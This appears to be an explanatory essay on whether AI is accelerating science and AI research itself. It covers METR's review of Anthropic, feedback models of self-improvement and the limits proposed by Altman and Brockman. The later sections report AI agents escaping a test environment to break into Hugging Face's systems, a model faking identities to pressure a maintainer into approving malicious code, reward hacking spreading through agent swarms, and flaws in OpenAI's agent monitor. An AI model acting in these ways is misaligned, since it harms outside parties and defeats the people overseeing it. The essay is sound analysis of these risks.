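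A controlled trial gives better evidence than either survey because it assigns access to the AI at random. In March 2026, Anthropic recruited quantitative social scientists who didn't yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them free access to Claude Code for two months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that six months after the start, the group with access had begun 14% more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers.

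The trial may have missed part of the benefit, because six months is a short time to finish a social science paper and some of the control group also used AI. Among those with free access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Still, an AI company published this result, which showed no increase in papers, even though it had every reason to hope for one.

Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents. They did produce more research than non-users, but they may have been more productive to begin with. In a large study of publications by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, which *Nature* published in January 2026, scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. They too may have been more productive already. AI-assisted research also covered a slightly narrower range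 of topics, and scientists in Google's survey reported a similar tilt towards safer questions. If AI draws everyone to the same popular subjects, the number of papers will grow faster than knowledge.

### A golden age, or harder ideas?

Optimists expect much more than these early gains. The economics writer Noah Smith titled an October 2026 essay *A golden age of science is coming*. Economists who share this hope describe AI as a possible "invention of a method of invention". Codreanu and colleagues explain that such an invention could make productivity grow faster for a long time, instead of raising it once. Faster AI research might also improve the machine itself. Of the scientists Anthropic surveyed, who already knew AI well, about 40% think models will carry out whole research projects independently by 2030, and 16% think this will never happen.

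However, there is evidence that ideas have become harder to find. In a 2020 paper, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They also found that research effort had to double every 13 years to keep the US economy as a whole growing at a steady rate.

If that trend continued, doing 100 times as much research in one year would produce much less than 100 years of progress. A century of progress at the recent pace would take nearly 4,000 times this year's research effort, because later discoveries would need far more work than early ones. Smaller gains would still be valuable. If AI doubled effective research effort, it would offset 13 years of growing difficulty, and a 16-fold increase would offset 52 years.

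AI could also change the trend. Ideas may be harder to find partly because each generation of scientists has more to learn before contributing, and a model trained on the existing literature doesn't have that problem. But some ideas are harder to find because the next experiment has to be bigger. Even with a model trained on every paper in particle physics, physicists may need a larger collider to find out whether heavier particles exist.

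## Can AI do AI research, and what would follow for safety?

AI now does a large and growing part of the everyday work of AI research, while people still decide what to work on. This matters more than automation in other fields because a machine for scientific discovery could use AI research to improve itself. If it did, much better machines could arrive sooner than expected from today's models, and perhaps before anyone knows how to supervise them. AI agents have already broken into another company's systems and deceived people during tests.

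### What the research intern does

"We now have an AI research intern," Altman told 2,500 developers on 29 September, according to Constantin. A year earlier, OpenAI had set the goals of building an intern and, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher. The intern seems to be more a way of working than a single product. OpenAI's researchers give jobs to coding agents, often several at once, and the agents write code, monitor training runs and fix what breaks.

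One effect, according to OpenAI, was that fewer people came to office hours during 2026. Several teams held these sessions for colleagues whose experiments wouldn't run, and one team stopped holding them.

To measure how often the agents succeed, OpenAI had another AI system review its researchers' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and classify the outcome. The success rates exclude sessions where the outcome was unclear. Those sessions probably include a lot of open-ended work, so the rates may be higher than they would be if OpenAI could score every session.

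But the rates are rising quickly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises new figures that OpenAI published on 18 November. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they gave agents, so part of the improvement may come from people learning what agents are good at.

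Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model).

An automated AI researcher would have to carry out whole projects, which is much harder than doing single tasks. Suppose a two-week project consists of ten day-long tasks, each of which has to succeed before the next can start. An agent with a 35% chance of success on each task would finish the project without help about once in 36,000 attempts. With a 90% chance on each task, it would finish about a third of the time. Real agents would do better because they can notice a failure and try again, but small improvements on single tasks still lead to large ones on long projects.

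It would also need good judgement about what to try. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output in August. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped come up with key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

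### Measurements from Anthropic and METR

Anthropic tried to measure the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The measure gives more weight to tasks that would take people longer, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the share alongside measures of how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power.

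None of this shows that the models themselves are improving faster. An agent can run all day and produce nothing useful, and a researcher can run twice as many experiments without learning twice as much. The best evidence on whether models are improving faster comes from METR, the non-profit testing organisation. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

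METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, perhaps 80%.

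| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October) | Researchers changed what they delegate |
| OpenAI: success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | The same |
| OpenAI: days of agent running time per researcher per day | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 (November report) | Running time may produce nothing |
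| Anthropic: share of AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | Claude supplied some of the ratings |
| METR: growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1 (March 2024 to October 2025) | 1.9 (since October 2025) | Covers only clearly specified tasks |

Readers can't check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The index also uses tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower.

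Still, METR had no product to sell, and its finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up this year's work by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### The feedback argument

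A more capable model does more of the work of AI research, so the company develops a better model sooner. That model does even more of the work, which speeds up development of the next one. Each step is plausible, and the measurements from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the first step has begun. But progress won't necessarily keep getting faster, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

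Suppose each new generation of models is an equal step up in ability, takes *k* times as much research work as the one before it, and makes research *s* times faster. The time between generations is then multiplied by *k*/*s* at every step. Progress accelerates if *s* is larger than *k* and slows down if *s* is smaller. The table starts with a generation that takes 12 months.

| Extra work for each step (*k*) | Speed gained from each step (*s*) | Second generation | Third | Fourth |
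|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 times | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |

In the top row, an endless series of generations would fit into 48 months, which is impossible, so something outside the formula would have to stop it. In the bottom row, progress gradually slows even though AI makes research faster every time. So a company on either path could truthfully report that AI had sped up its research.

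METR's factor of 1.9 measures how much faster Anthropic has become, but that could be a single jump, so it isn't enough to tell which row is closer to the truth. Predicting a runaway process also requires knowing how much harder the next step will be. METR reported no strong diminishing returns, which is a reason to think that *k* is fairly small for now. Other fields give reason for caution. For example, the number of researchers needed to keep doubling the transistors on a chip has increased 18-fold.

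Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he lists ways it could fail to happen. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that the company's research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

The exact dates deserve little weight. The easiest tasks to automate go first, so a rise from 1% to 26% in six months may level off when the hard ones are left.

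### Do computing power and experiments hold it back?

Researchers can't know whether an idea for improving a model works until they test it, and testing requires chips. Some ideas help small models but not large ones, so the decisive test can occupy many chips for weeks. A thousand brilliant AI agents sharing one data centre would spend most of their time waiting for chips. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

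METR's Thomas Kwa applies the reasoning of Amdahl's law to programming. If coding takes up half of everyone's time and nothing else gets faster, instant coding would at most double a company's output. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

A less extreme view is that labour and computing power can partly replace each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

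(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Labour here includes both people and AI. With ten times the labour and the same chips, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. So limited computing power slows the feedback but doesn't stop it. In the top row of the table, where each step takes 1.5 times as much work, effective labour would have to slightly more than double with each generation to keep the pace steady.

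The main reply is that METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic, found none that would prevent further acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). AI can also get more from the same chips by choosing better experiments or finding ways to train models with less compute.

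Tadepalli answers that AI companies use chips to test ideas as well as to train models, so if AI gives a company more ideas, it has good reason to buy more chips to test them. Suppose Anthropic doubled both its effective research labour and its computing power for experiments. Progress would double, but the extra labour alone would have multiplied it by only 1.46, so less than half of the gain would come from labour. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the actual acceleration, while METR estimates 80%.

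If Tadepalli is right, the feedback can run only about as fast as companies add chips, and governments could slow it by restricting the computing power that companies use for research. It is hard to choose between the two estimates because Anthropic redacted METR's details about bottlenecks. In both estimates, AI contributes substantially to the acceleration. METR adds that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

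### Research too fast for people to follow

Agents run for a total of 5.7 days per researcher per day, so a researcher who checked their work around the clock would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. That is plenty of time to check a log file but very little to check a subtle change to how a model learns. If the agents' share of the work keeps growing, people will have to rely on other AI systems to check it.

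Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He called for the industry to slow down. His call came in the middle of the period in which METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace. OpenAI wrote that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and can't assume that safety research will keep up.

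Companies' warning systems may also react late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also says Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration under way.

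Monitoring has also had gaps. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified the fixes. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had failed to disclose it.

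### Systems that learn to satisfy the grader

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether or not it is what the developers wanted. Suppose an agent has to make a model better at answering medical questions, and a program grades the model on a set of test questions. The agent could find a better training method, or it could add the test questions to the training data. Both raise the score, but the second, which researchers call reward hacking, is much easier.

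Two incidents suggest how far agents will go to complete a task. During a test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and returned with an answer. Altman called this OpenAI's biggest wake-up call, according to Fortune. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but the model had tried to get past the person checking its work instead of improving the work.

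Swarms of research agents could make the problem worse, because agents share methods that work, and a cheat that earns a high score looks like one. Suppose each agent shares its work with five others, and each recipient has a 40% chance of copying a cheat. Every cheat then leads to two more on average, and cheating keeps spreading until no new agents are left to copy it. If the chance is only 10%, cheating usually dies out.

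Mathematics has some protection, because Lean rejects a false proof however many agents endorse it. Even there, agents that have learned to look for loopholes may waste a lot of computing power or exploit a badly written formal statement. AI research has less protection, because it relies mostly on benchmark scores and other models' judgements to check results. If a company trained its next model on the results of a cheating swarm, it could build the swarm's mistakes into that model.

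A company could partly remedy this by keeping groups of agents separate, so that a cheat in one group doesn't spread to the others, though it would lose some of the benefit of sharing. It could also keep a second set of tests that the agents never see.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, fears that this kind of problem could end in disaster. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said at the same event that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

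Christiano's warning is a judgement, and "high" could mean many different probabilities. The Hugging Face break-in and the fake identities support one part of it, that models will break rules to complete a task. Seizing power would require much more than that, because systems would also have to pursue a goal over a long time, hide what they are doing and defeat the people trying to stop them. The feedback argument makes the warning harder to dismiss because it gives a reason why systems with those abilities might arrive within three years.

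### Altman and Brockman's proposal

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

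They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But they didn't say where to set it, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to those that don't.

To measure ability, they suggest perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the week before. It shows how well a model predicts text. For each token, you take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

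loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*, and perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the right tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, which means its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Perplexity is a useful measure because it gives a single number that doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as most benchmarks do. It also captures gains from better methods, which a limit on computing power alone would miss. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they show competitors where the company stands. He said he did so because shared safety measures are urgent, as quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

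Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures too and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but says a limit based on it would have drawbacks that a complete system of limits would have to make up for.

Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Companies measure loss after a model has learned to predict text and before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in mathematical ability. A company that had reached the limit could stop improving the first stage and use its chips for the second. That would be especially unfortunate, because reinforcement learning is where models are most likely to learn to satisfy the grader.

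Pachocki had suggested basing the limits on loss together with other measurements, so this weakness is an objection to using perplexity alone, not to the whole plan. A better set of measures might include the length of the research tasks that models complete and how often monitors catch cheating that testers plant. An independent party would still have to verify the numbers, and METR's stay at Anthropic shows how hard that could be. The company redacted evidence and dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable.

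### Can Altman have both limits and faster discovery?

The day after he proposed limits, Altman said at re:Invent that OpenAI's next class of models would be more intelligent than anything people know of. Both statements can be sincere, since he had told Axios in September that he suspected OpenAI's pace would from then on depend on how fast it could make its models safe. Repeated surprises are also a good reason to agree on limits in advance, and Altman told Fortune that he hadn't expected the Navier–Stokes result so soon.

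A limit on how capable models become would not stop them from making discoveries, because companies could run the permitted models for longer, on more problems and with better checkers. In biology, a pause in model development might not slow discovery much for a while, because laboratories already have more hypotheses than they can test. A pause would slow mathematics and AI research more, because better models quickly give better results in those fields.

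OpenAI's experience in August suggests what companies would do with the spare computing power. New security rules cut the chips it used for Astra-class reinforcement learning by 59.2% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Under a limit, companies could similarly shift more computing power to medicine or materials, or to swarms of slightly weaker models that look for ways to build stronger ones. Any progress those swarms made wouldn't show up in perplexity measurements until someone trained the stronger model.

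The harder conflict is over the automated AI researcher, which OpenAI still aims to build by March 2028. OpenAI argues that such a system could also do safety research. If so, faster discovery would help companies meet the conditions for passing each limit. But they would then be relying on AI systems to show that AI systems are safe, in a field with no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. An agent that has learned to satisfy its grader could produce safety research that is very convincing but wrong. Until people can reliably check such work, the proposal and the 2028 goal conflict, and Altman hasn't said which would take priority.
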